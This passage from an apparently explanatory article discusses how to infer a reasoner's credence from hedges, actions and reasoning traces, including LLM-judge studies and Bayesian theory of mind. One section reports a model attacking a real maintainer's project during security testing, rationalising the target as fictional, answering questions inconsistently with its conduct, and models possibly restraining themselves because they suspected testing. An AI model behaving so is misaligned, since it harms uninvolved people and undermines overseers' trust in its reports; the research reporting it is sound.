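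Wintle and colleagues' 13 points mix variation between people with variation within each person, because each participant read "likely" in two different sentences. A judge can correct for differences between writers by learning each writer's habits, but cannot correct for a writer who uses the same word for 0.70 one day and 0.90 the next.

### Correcting for the writer's habits

A writer and a reader can each use "likely" consistently but mean different probabilities by it. The range the word covers depends on the writer's other probability words, as with Schuster and Degen's three speakers, but a reader tends to interpret it through their own vocabulary. Readers' views about the event can further distort their interpretation.

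The remedy is to collect earlier texts by the same writer for which the probability is known, perhaps because the writer also recorded a number or placed a bet. The judge can then see what "likely" has meant in this writer's hands. But a few texts may be unrepresentative, so the best estimate lies somewhere between the writer's own average and the average for writers in general:

$$\hat m = w\,\bar p + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

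Here $\bar p$ is the average probability behind the word in $n$ earlier texts by this writer, and $\mu$ is the average across writers. The standard deviation $\tau$ measures how much writers differ from each other, and $\sigma$ measures how much one writer's use varies from text to text. The weight $w$ on the writer's own record grows with $n$ and is larger when writers differ a lot and each is consistent.

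As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the bridge engineer writes that the bridge is "likely" to reopen by June. Across writers, "likely" averages 0.73, with $\tau = 0.12$ and $\sigma = 0.08$. In four earlier reports where the engineer wrote "likely", the recorded probabilities were 0.78, 0.95, 0.82 and 0.93, which average 0.87. Then

$$w = \frac{0.0144}{0.0144 + 0.0064/4} = 0.90, \qquad \hat m = 0.90 \times 0.87 + 0.10 \times 0.73 \approx 0.86.$$

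The correction moves the attribution from 0.73 to 0.86. With only the first of the four reports, the weight would be 0.69 and the estimate 0.76. The correction also reduces the standard deviation of the judge's error, from about 0.14 with no earlier reports to about 0.09 with four. More reports cannot bring it below 0.08, because the engineer's own use of the word varies by that much.

The earlier texts should concern claims like the present one. Suppose the engineer's past reports were mostly about routine repairs that nearly always finished on time. Most of the engineer's probabilities would have been high, so the average behind "likely" would be high too, even if the engineer would use the word for anything above 0.65. Applying that average to a difficult repair would overstate the engineer's confidence. To reduce this problem, the judge can record how often the writer chooses each word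 at each level of probability, which is $P(T \mid c)$ in Bayes' rule. The judge can then combine that with a separate estimate of how confident the writer is likely to be about the new kind of claim.

### Scoring certainty from a model's hedges

Researchers can also have one language model judge how certain another one sounds. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, did this for 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. They asked each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its wording if it was unsure. A program then deleted the stated confidence, and Llama 4 Maverick scored how certain the remaining text sounded, guided by a few worked examples.

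Averaged over all the models, the hedge scores did better than both the stated numbers and scores based on word probabilities. They improved expected calibration error and ROC-AUC by roughly 10% each over the next best method. However, results varied widely between models, as these five show.

| Model | Calibration error, stated number | Calibration error, hedges | ROC-AUC, stated number | ROC-AUC, hedges |
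|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.767 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.683 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 beta | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

The hedge scores outperform the stated numbers by the widest margin where the stated numbers are nearly useless. For stronger models, the two methods often perform similarly, and for Grok 3 beta and DeepSeek-reasoner the stated numbers do better on both measures.

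Even the good results for small models are partly accidental. Tao and colleagues noticed that these models often didn't follow the instructions or expressed no uncertainty. The judge tended to give low certainty scores to such responses, many of which were wrong, so the scores separated right from wrong answers without measuring the models' confidence.

Tao and colleagues compared the judge's scores for the hedges with whether the answers were correct. The judge was given the question and answer along with the hedges, so it could have lowered its score when it detected a mistake, as GPT-4o-mini could when it was given DeepSeek's traces. A separate check came closer to testing how the judge interprets the words themselves. Tao and colleagues gave it statements it couldn't check, such as that Laura believes it is "somewhat likely" that her boss owns a blue car. The scores rose with the strength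 of the phrase. This shows that the judge ranks common hedges sensibly, but not that a model that writes "somewhat likely" has the matching credence.

### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva took up that question in 2024, with a few commercial models and two sets of short factual questions. They treated a response as a series of assertions and compared how decisively the model worded each one with how confident it was. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, use the same measure. In the response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", the second assertion is less decisive than the first. For a response $R$ with assertions $A_1, \dots, A_N$, the faithfulness score is

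$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|.$$

A judge model rates the decisiveness, $\text{dec}$, from 0 to 1. The confidence, $\text{conf}$, is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree with the assertion. The final score averages $F$ over responses, weighting each confidence level equally. Otherwise, a model that was nearly always sure could score well without ever hedging.

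A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its score $F$ equals its confidence and averages 0.50 when confidence levels are evenly spread. A model that worded everything with a decisiveness of 0.50 would average 0.75, even though its hedges would carry no information about its confidence. $F$ should therefore be reported with the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

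Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets. When the prompt did not ask the models to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often did not hedge even when their repeated answers disagreed. Choosing the best of several prompts for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. But across datasets and prompts, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. More elaborate prompts, which told models to reflect on their own confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

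The scores also depend on how well the judge rates decisiveness. Liu and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 answers and compared judges' ratings with the average human rating of each hedge. Ratings from the 2024 scoring set-up correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their own set-up. Some of the apparent mismatch between hedges and confidence, especially in the earliest work, may therefore have come from errors in the judge's ratings.

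All of these scores assume that a model's hedges mean what people would mean by them. A model could instead use hedges in its own consistent way, such as reliably using "perhaps" when its confidence is 0.90. A judge who knew this could correct for it, as with the engineer. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they calculated the average confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions, then used it to predict the model's confidence when the same hedge appeared in its answers to new questions.

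The mean error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, when the averages came from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different one. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. One reason is that the same hedge tends to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model gets more answers right. A codebook for a model's hedges is worth making, but it has to be based on the same kind of question it will be used on.

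Hedges can be uninformative even when errors within a dataset are small. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error, at 0.08, but its average confidence hardly varied from one hedge to another, so a judge would have done almost as well by ignoring which hedge it used.

Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked hedges across datasets came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For such models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is much more informative than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly". The prompt allowed at most one hedge per sentence in these answers, so long reasoning traces could differ.

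Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the decisiveness of each step in a reasoning trace with three measures of the model's confidence. The strength of the relationship depended heavily on the measure. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities, but only 0.10 with the share of resampled steps that agreed with the original. Prompts that had made ordinary models' hedges more faithful made almost no difference to the reasoning models.

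The low figure is more worrying for attribution, because resampling comes closer to measuring what the model would conclude. But Gani and colleagues resampled individual steps, and a step can change for reasons unrelated to belief. A model that is sure the bridge will reopen might discuss the load test in one continuation and the contractor in another. The results show that hedges are a poor guide to how stable each step is. They do not show how well the hedges in the concluding sentences match the model's final credence.

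### What hedges leave out

Writers often hedge for reasons other than doubt. An engineer who is certain that a colleague's load figure is wrong may still write "you might want to check the load figure" to be polite, and a judge who took "might" literally would wrongly infer doubt. A hedge may also apply to only one of the writer's claims. Someone who writes "I think the deck weighs 400 tonnes" is expressing doubt about the weight, but may be quite sure that the bridge will reopen whatever the deck weighs. Before turning a hedge into a number, the judge needs to check that it applies to the claim in question.

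Two phrases can also express the same probability but lead readers to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe research in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group gave the two phrases the same numbers. A writer has reason to choose the phrase that supports their recommendation, so a judge who relies on tone may mistake a difference in recommendation for a difference in credence.

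House style can make the same words mean different things in different organisations. In Kent's office, "we believe" belonged with "probable", at about 75%. If an organisation puts "we believe" in front of every conclusion, the judge can't infer a probability from it. Style can also hide that the writer has not settled on any odds. Kent complained that colleagues he called "poets" liked phrases such as "may well" because they suggested odds without committing the writer to them.

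Training has a similar effect on language models. If human or automated raters give confident-sounding answers higher scores, the model can learn to drop its hedges whether or not it is sure. Gani and colleagues did not test the effect of such ratings directly, but they found that training can move tone and confidence in opposite directions. They compared Qwen3-8B with a model built on the same base and trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The second model sounded more decisive but had lower confidence, as measured from word probabilities.

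Training can also produce hesitant wording that has little to do with doubt. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me double-check" before rechecking a step. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had learned to reason from a large collection of DeepSeek-R1's traces. On graduate-level questions, the typical output grew from about 800 to 7,300 tokens (words or parts of words), and its average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 because the model had picked up hesitant wording from the traces. Yet a confidence measure based on word probabilities and internal activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89.

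If one model writes "wait" more often in its traces than another, a judge should not conclude that it is less sure. Comparing traces from the same model is more useful, as with DeepSeek-R1's backtracking, provided the judge knows how often that model writes "wait" when it is sure.

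## Inferring belief from what the reasoner does and argues

A reasoner's choices, as well as its hedges, can be signs of what it believes. Suppose the manager of a bus company hires drivers for a route over the closed bridge, starting on 1 June. The manager has said nothing about the repairs, but an observer would conclude that the manager expects the bridge to be open by then. The observer is assuming that the manager wants the drivers to have work. Someone reading a trace can draw similar conclusions from choices such as which possibilities the reasoner examines, which steps it checks twice and when it stops.

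### Running a model of action backwards

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others. *Bayesian theory of mind* is a formal account of how people do it. It starts with a model of how beliefs and goals produce actions, then runs the model backwards. For an action $a$, a belief $b$ and a goal $g$,

$$P(g,b \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g,b)\,P(g)\,P(b).$$

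This uses Bayes' rule in the same way as for a trace, but with an action in place of the text and the goal as a second unknown, so the observer has to infer the goal and the belief together. Writing $P(g)$ and $P(b)$ as separate factors assumes that what the agent wants doesn't influence what it believes.

The model of action usually treats the agent as roughly rational:

$$P(a \mid b,g) \propto e^{-\beta\,Q_g(b,a)}.$$

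Here $Q_g(b,a)$ is the penalty an agent with belief $b$ can expect to incur in reaching its goal $g$ if it takes action $a$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. The agent acts at random when $\beta$ is zero, and when $\beta$ is high it almost never picks an action whose expected penalty is much higher than the lowest available.

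*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this account on 100 people who watched a player move through a maze. The player wanted one of four gems. Some gems lay behind locked doors, and the keys could be inside closed boxes. In one maze the player seemed to need a blue key but walked straight past box 1. Participants concluded that the player did not believe box 1 held a blue key, and the model's output matched their judgment. Across all the mazes, the model's scores for statements about the player's beliefs correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings. For a version of the model that assumed the player would head straight for the gem, with no detours for keys, the correlation was at most 0.19.

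In the model, the player already knew what was in every box. The observers could be unsure what the player believed, but they had no degree of belief to infer because the player was always certain and correct.

### LaBToM, step by step

A second study by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), dropped that assumption. Its model, LaBToM, takes as input the moves of a player who can see the whole maze except the contents of two or three boxes. It represents the player's belief by dividing three equal units of probability among the possible arrangements of keys. Each combination of goal, arrangement and initial belief is a hypothesis, and the model updates the weights of all of them, between a hundred and several thousand, after every move.

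A smaller maze, invented for illustration, shows the arithmetic. A key is in either box 1 on the left or box 2 on the right, and a player who wants it stands in the corridor between them. The player's belief divides three units of probability between the boxes, so the player's credence that the key is in box 1 can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The observer gives these four belief states equal weight, and then the player takes two steps to the left. LaBToM finds the cost of each step by computing the shortest path to the key for each possible key location and averaging over the player's belief. With LaBToM's fitted $\beta$ of about 2.8 and a cost of 1 per step, the weights change as follows.

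| Player's credence in box 1 | Chance of stepping left | Weight at the start | Weight after one step | Weight after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2/3 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The observer's average estimate of the player's credence rises from 0.50 to 0.81 and then 0.85. The second step adds little because a player with a credence of 2/3 would walk left almost as reliably as one who was certain. Actions generally show which option an agent favours much more clearly than how strongly the agent favours it.

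When the player opens a box and finds it empty, LaBToM removes every arrangement with a key in that box from the player's belief. The player's *current* credence that the box holds a key falls to zero, but the observer's estimate of the player's *initial* credence stays high because the player went to that box first.

In the last step, a small language model translates an English sentence about the player's beliefs into a formula that compares the player's credence with a threshold. "The player believes that the key is in box 1" requires a credence of at least 0.75, "likely" requires at least 0.70 and "might" at least 0.20. In the illustration, only a player with a credence of 1 meets the threshold for "believes", so after one step the sentence has a probability of 0.50. For "might", the probability is almost 1.

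LaBToM then adjusts the result as if the sentence and its negation had started out equally probable. The score becomes

$$\bar L = \frac{P(\text{actions} \mid \text{sentence true})}{P(\text{actions} \mid \text{sentence true}) + P(\text{actions} \mid \text{sentence false})},$$

which is 0.75 for "believes" after one step. This fits people's ratings better than the unadjusted probability does. It seems that people rate a belief sentence by how strongly the evidence favours it, and stay near the middle of the scale when there is none.

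The thresholds are less exact than they look. Ying and colleagues started from published values and adjusted them in steps of 0.05 to match human ratings. But with only three units of probability, the player's credence is never strictly between 2/3 and 1, so thresholds of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95 all give identical results. The fit therefore cannot show that "believes" is stronger than "likely". Even the worst-fitting thresholds within 0.20 of their starting values gave an overall correlation of 0.71.

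### How well it matched people, and what that shows about text

Ying and colleagues had 42 people watch the mazes and write sentences about the player's beliefs. About 200 others rated a selection of these sentences, plus some deliberately implausible ones, from 1 to 7. The language models received the same instructions, along with an image or video and a written account of the moves. In their best set-ups, their input also included people's ratings of the four other sentences about the same maze.

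| Model | Correlation, all sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM with a player who does not plan | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM with a player who knows everything | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

GPT-4o often gave scores of 0.8 or more to sentences that people found quite unlikely, as if its scores reflected evidence for a belief but not evidence against it. Both language models date from 2024 and have been replaced by far more capable ones, so their results are more dated than the comparison between versions of LaBToM. That comparison shows that matching people's judgements in this task requires modelling the player as someone who plans and can be mistaken.

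The correlations measure how closely LaBToM agrees with human observers. The experimenters designed the player's moves and did not measure any credence in the player, so neither set of judgments could be checked against one. LaBToM and people judge similarly, and both could be wrong in the same way. People sometimes had good reasons for disagreeing with LaBToM. For example, they were reluctant to say that a player *knew* what was in a box it had not opened, however confidently it walked to the box, while LaBToM counts any true belief as knowledge.

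LaBToM inferred beliefs from movement, not prose, and the sentences in the experiment were only claims to be rated. The experiment supports the general method of inferring belief by asking what an agent with that belief would do, but it does not show that the method works on a written argument.

### What a model of writing would need

In a maze, a computer can list every possible move and calculate how much effort each one takes. A comparable model of writing would need a list of moves in an argument, such as raising an alternative, rechecking a step or giving the answer. It would also need the writer's goal and an estimate of how likely the writer is to make each move at a given credence. Unlike the maze model, it would have to allow for a writer changing its mind by thinking, without observing anything new.

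The alternatives a writer considers are one source of evidence about how strongly the writer believes something. A planner who gives a bridge a 0.60 chance of reopening by June has good reason to work out a detour in detail, while one who gives it a 0.95 chance has little reason to. Rechecking can also show which claims the writer doubts. An engineer who rechecks the load figure three times but never the delivery dates is probably less sure of the load.

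The point at which the search stops can even give a number, under strong assumptions. Suppose an engineer has calculated that the deck will hold. Another check takes 2 hours and catches half of all mistakes, and a mistake that slips through costs $L$ hours. With a credence $p$ that the calculation is right, another check is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\times \tfrac{1}{2} \times L > 2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{4}{L}.$$

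If $L$ is 100, the engineer should keep checking until $p$ reaches 0.96. Each check that finds nothing doubles the odds that the calculation is right, so an engineer who checks exactly twice and then stops must have started with a credence between 0.86 and 0.92. If $L$ is 10, the engineer stops at 0.60, and the same two checks imply a starting credence between 0.27 and 0.43. These figures are invented, but they show that the inferred credence depends heavily on what the writer has at stake.

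Language models may not check so efficiently. A model may keep rechecking after it has settled on an answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did, and a judge applying the engineer's rule would then infer serious doubt. A usable model of writing would need a ratio for every kind of move, like the one for DeepSeek-R1's backtracking, and each ratio would have to be tied to a known reasoner and kind of question.

### What an agent believes and how strongly

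Most theory-of-mind tests measure only what an agent believes, not how strongly. In a *false-belief test*, the agent misses an important event. Suppose an engineer goes on holiday expecting a load test on Monday, and the town then cancels it. The judge should answer that the engineer still expects the load test on Monday, even though the judge knows it was cancelled. In a *graded-belief test*, the judge estimates how probable the engineer thinks it is that the load test will happen on Monday. A judge could pass every false-belief test and still be unable to tell a credence of 0.60 from one of 0.95.

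Models' results on false-belief tests have depended heavily on the form of the test. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites Ullman (2023), who found that models failed standard tasks after trivial alterations. It also cites Suzgun and colleagues (2025), who concluded that models could not reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact.

The maze experiment came closer to a graded test because some of its sentences used words such as "likely" and "uncertain". On such sentences about the player's current beliefs, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.63 at best, compared with 0.76 for LaBToM when its translations were correct. For initial beliefs, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.48 without examples of human ratings and 0.01 with four examples in the prompt. GPT-4o was therefore not dependable at this task, though these results are also from 2024. Tao and colleagues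 more recently ran a graded test of how Llama 4 Maverick scored hedges, but they checked only whether the model put the phrases in the right order.

Neither kind of test replaces scoring attributions against reference credences. False-belief tests are still worth running first because they can show that a judge confuses the reasoner's information with its own, though passing one is less informative than failing it.

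### Moore's paradox

A judge might also give the right answer about a speaker without working out what the speaker would say. Zheng and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but asserting them together would be absurd. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to this puzzle in 1942. The usual explanation is that the speaker implies that they believe it is raining by asserting it, and then denies believing it.

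Zheng and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models generally found the paradoxical sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But models with reasoning accepted a paradoxical sentence 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not vouching for it. The increase for an ordinary sentence was 6 points.

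So far the models seem to judge a speaker's belief competently. Zheng and colleagues then asked each model two sets of questions. In the first, the model estimated how likely Robin was to say each of four things in each of twelve situations. In the second, given Robin's words, it estimated how likely each situation was. These estimates correspond to $P(T \mid c)$ and $P(c \mid T)$ in the attribution formula. A judge who derives the second from the first should consider only situations in which it thinks Robin would say those words.

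Most models did not meet this standard. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but still believes it is false. For example, Robin has read the safety report on a glass walkway but can't believe it will hold. Most models thought Robin would say "The walkway is not safe" rather than the paradoxical sentence. When given the paradoxical sentence, though, they accepted this situation as a possible explanation for it. Of the situations in which models thought Robin would not say the sentence, they accepted 2% to 34% as explanations when run without reasoning and 27% to 58% when run with it, depending on the model family. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were fully consistent.

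The models seem to have recalled a rule about the paradox, since Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Moore's paradox is famous, so these results may be a poor guide to how models handle less familiar sentences, and larger commercial models might do better. A model may also attribute the right belief to Robin even if that belief is inconsistent with what it predicts Robin would say. On one account, asserting something requires good evidence for it rather than belief in it, so Robin could sensibly say the paradoxical sentence about the walkway, and the models' mistake is in their predictions of what Robin would say.

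A recalled rule is most likely to fail with an unusual writer, such as the engineer who says "probably" when nearly sure. Anyone using a model as a judge can run the same check on it by asking the model what the writer would say at credences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, asking separately what credence the writer's words indicate, and seeing whether the answers are consistent.

### When the goal is unknown

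A judge who knows what an agent wants can often infer its belief from what it does. If the judge doesn't know the agent's goal, very different beliefs can explain the same action. The bus manager might hire drivers while giving the bridge only a 0.30 chance of reopening, if having no drivers would cost far more than paying idle ones. Or the manager might not care whether the drivers have anything to do.

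This became a practical problem in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and described the people it was targeting as "personas". In August, the institute's researchers said they were not yet sure to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

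*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the institute replayed the incident. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add information that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when allowed to continue, it attacked no less often than before, and with all sixteen edits it continued the attack in every run.

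This has two main explanations. The model may have disbelieved the new information while it was working, whatever it said when asked. Or it may have believed that the maintainer was real, but that belief did not guide its actions. The actions are the same in both cases, but a judge should attribute a low credence that the target was real in the first case and a high one in the second.

Some of the evidence suggests that the model did not believe the maintainer was simulated. It often stated that the maintainer was, but gave bad reasons. For instance, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human maintainer who used such assistants would have the same file, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion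 that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested.

The model's answers to direct questions suggest the opposite. But they came from separate continuations, and a direct question may have made the model weigh evidence that it ignored while working. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people, but only three still showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. In many of the runs where models attacked, their reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people, so the belief may not have affected their decisions.

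In a further test, the summary had an added section with an instruction not to attack, and the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model could evidently act on the summary's contents, but this does not show which explanation is right. A model might obey the instruction whether it thought the target was fictional or knew the target was real and did not mind harming it.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 likely engages in a form of "motivated reasoning", leaning towards conclusions that would make it acceptable to carry on with the task. They also note that its answers are inconsistent with its conduct, and suggest that its training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They acknowledge that the reasoning and the answers are hard to verify because both come from the model under investigation. Anthropic analysed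 similar incidents and also found biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, along with a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task.

Bayesian theory of mind assumes that an observer can assign separate prior probabilities to a reasoner's beliefs and goals. Motivated reasoning breaks this assumption. If a model believes that its target is simulated *because* it wants to finish the task, its belief depends on its goal. In the replay, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence did not support it, which is a sign of motivated reasoning.

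Restraint is just as ambiguous. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver a malicious payload to an outside target. When they held back, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. Opus 5.5 also often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. A reader who saw only the actions could not have told whether a model thought the attack was wrong, thought it would not work, or thought someone was watching.

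## Writing the judge's instructions and deciding what it sees

Small differences in the wording of a language-model judge's instructions can change which quantity it reports. A researcher may want the reasoner's credence but phrase the request so that a judge that follows it gives its own opinion or predicts an answer. The mistake is easy to miss because the response is plausible either way.

### What published instructions ask for

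In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose batches of experiments, for example which solvent and temperature to try next in a chemical reaction. A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning behind each batch and estimated which solvent and which temperature the model believed were best.

The table compares this judge's task with the tasks in five studies already described. The last column shows how a judge that followed each set of instructions exactly would respond in the bridge example, where the reasoner ends at 0.80 and the judge's own opinion is 0.63.

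| Study | What the judge reads | What it has to report | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The claim and all the steps at once | Its own probability after each step | 0.63 at the end |
| *Read Your Own Mind* | The trace and a list of possible answers | The answer the writer will give | "Yes" |
| Boppana and colleagues | The question, the options and part of the trace | The answer the model will choose, or "N/A" | "Yes" |
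| Tao and colleagues | The question and the model's response | How certain the model is of its answer | 0.80 |
| Akke and colleagues | The options and the trace | The reasoner's probability for each option | "Yes" 0.80, "no" 0.20 |
| Du and colleagues | The trace | The steps that changed the likely answer | Perhaps the step about the new deck |

He and colleagues set out to measure *expressed* belief, the confidence that a model's output conveys to a reader. But in their published prompt, they ask the judge for "your belief" in the claim, "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer". The list of steps starts with a blank one, where the judge records its opinion before reading any reasoning. In the bridge example, a judge that followed this prompt would enter 0.30 for the blank step and 0.63 for the last one, while the reasoner's own belief went from 0.50 to 0.80.

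The judge may not have taken its instructions literally. It had to put each number in a field labelled "belief", attached to a step of someone else's reasoning, and a model could easily take that to mean the reasoner's belief. The checks that He and colleagues report cannot settle whether the judge read it that way.

Akke and colleagues also call their judge an independent observer, but they tell it to estimate the agent's belief, "not your own opinion, and not the ground truth". They instruct it to put more probability on options the agent argues for in its reasoning and less on those the agent doubts or never supports, and to spread the probability out when the agent seems unsure.

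Tao and colleagues rightly ask how certain the model is, but their scale differs from a credence scale. A score near 0 means that the model is highly uncertain, and a response that dodges the question must get exactly 0. On a credence scale, a reasoner with no idea whether the bridge will reopen might be at 0.50.

The worked examples in their prompt complicate the scale further. All four are about which episode shows a television character getting a new job. An answer that says "I think" it was episode 2 scores 0.8, and a much more hesitant version of the same answer scores 0.6. An unhedged statement that it was either the first or the second episode scores 0.5. That is a sensible probability for each episode, but the writer may be quite sure it was one of the two.

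When Tao and colleagues tested their judge on everyday statements about people such as Laura, they used a different question. They asked how probable the statement was "from their perspective", considering the hedging words, which is closer to asking for a credence. Good results with that wording do not show how the judge interpreted the instructions used to score the 80 models.

Predicting the answer, as in *Read Your Own Mind* and Boppana and colleagues' study, is useful for learning early what a model will conclude. But it is a poor measure of credence, as is a resampling frequency.

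Du and colleagues wanted their judges to find the steps that matter, defined as those with at least a 95% probability of having moved the resampling frequency by more than 0.10 in either direction. A judge could identify every such step without knowing how confident the reasoner was before or after it. To get the frequency itself, a researcher could ask the judge, "If the writer continued from here 50 separate times, how many times would the answer be yes?" The researcher should then score the reply against real continuations, not against a stated probability.

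Instructions can also mislead the judge about who wrote the text. In *Read Your Own Mind*, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that "a person" had written DeepSeek's reasoning. They had also lengthened the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever DeepSeek stopped before using its full allowance of text. A judge that took each added "Wait" for a person's second thoughts would find doubt that DeepSeek had not expressed. It is better to tell the judge that a language model wrote the reasoning and what the researchers added to it.

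### The question and the correct answer

The judge needs the exact claim, but a judge that knows the question can try to answer it, which can make it seem better at reading the reasoning than it is. Du and colleagues examined a small Qwen model that reasoned at length about mathematics problems. In 61% of its responses, the chance of reaching the correct answer was above one half from the first step. A judge that solved the problems itself could predict many of the model's answers without using the reasoning.

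Hiding the question from the judge may not help much, because the trace often reveals it. In an example from *Read Your Own Mind*, DeepSeek starts by writing that it needs to work out where the Fitzwilliam Museum is. Boppana and colleagues instead show the judge the question and tell it, "Do not solve the question yourself." Showing the question is more practical, provided that a judge without the trace serves as a baseline.

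In one version of their tasks, Akke and colleagues removed the subject matter by replacing the chemicals with unrelated words, so the model chose among plants, vehicles and animals without being told what they stood for. A judge can't use knowledge of chemistry to predict whether "spruce" or "dogwood" will give a better result, so it has to rely on the text. The drawback is that the reasoner can't use that knowledge either, and its reasoning may differ from the kind the researcher cares about.

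The judge should never see the correct answer, which can be included by accident. In *Read Your Own Mind*, GPT-4o-mini first read the whole trace and listed the answers DeepSeek had considered. Its instructions were to add the correct answer if it was missing, along with DeepSeek's final answer and an "Other / Unknown" option. GPT-4o-mini then used this list to predict DeepSeek's answer, even when it saw only a shorter piece of the reasoning.

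The list therefore contained information from parts of the trace that the judge had not yet read. Adding the correct answer also causes a problem. If DeepSeek never considered the correct answer, its own answer was wrong, and the list gained an extra option. GPT-4o-mini might recognise that option as correct and give it some probability. GPT-4o-mini's measured uncertainty would then rise just when DeepSeek was wrong, so it would seem better at detecting DeepSeek's errors even if it were no better at inferring DeepSeek's confidence from the trace. A safer list contains only the answers in the part of the trace that the judge has read, plus "another answer".

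### The final answer and later steps

The judge should see the reasoner's conclusion if the goal is to find out what the reasoner finally believed, because the conclusion is usually the best evidence of that. But researchers have to remove it if they want to know how much the earlier reasoning reveals.

Akke and colleagues' judge could see the model's final choices and might have assigned all the probability to those choices. Two results suggest that it did more than that. In 35% of batches, an option the judge rated highest was not among those chosen. The judge also gave an average probability of 0.32 to chosen options that the reasoning had discussed as good, bad or worth exploring, compared with 0.14 for chosen options without such discussion.

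Deleting the stated confidence, as Tao and colleagues do, may not be enough, because a trace can discuss confidence throughout, especially if the researcher encourages it. *Read Your Own Mind* instructed DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. In the museum example, DeepSeek wrote "My confidence is high" shortly before giving a figure of 95%. A reader can recover the confidence from such a trace with little inference, so the results may not carry over to reasoning produced without that instruction.

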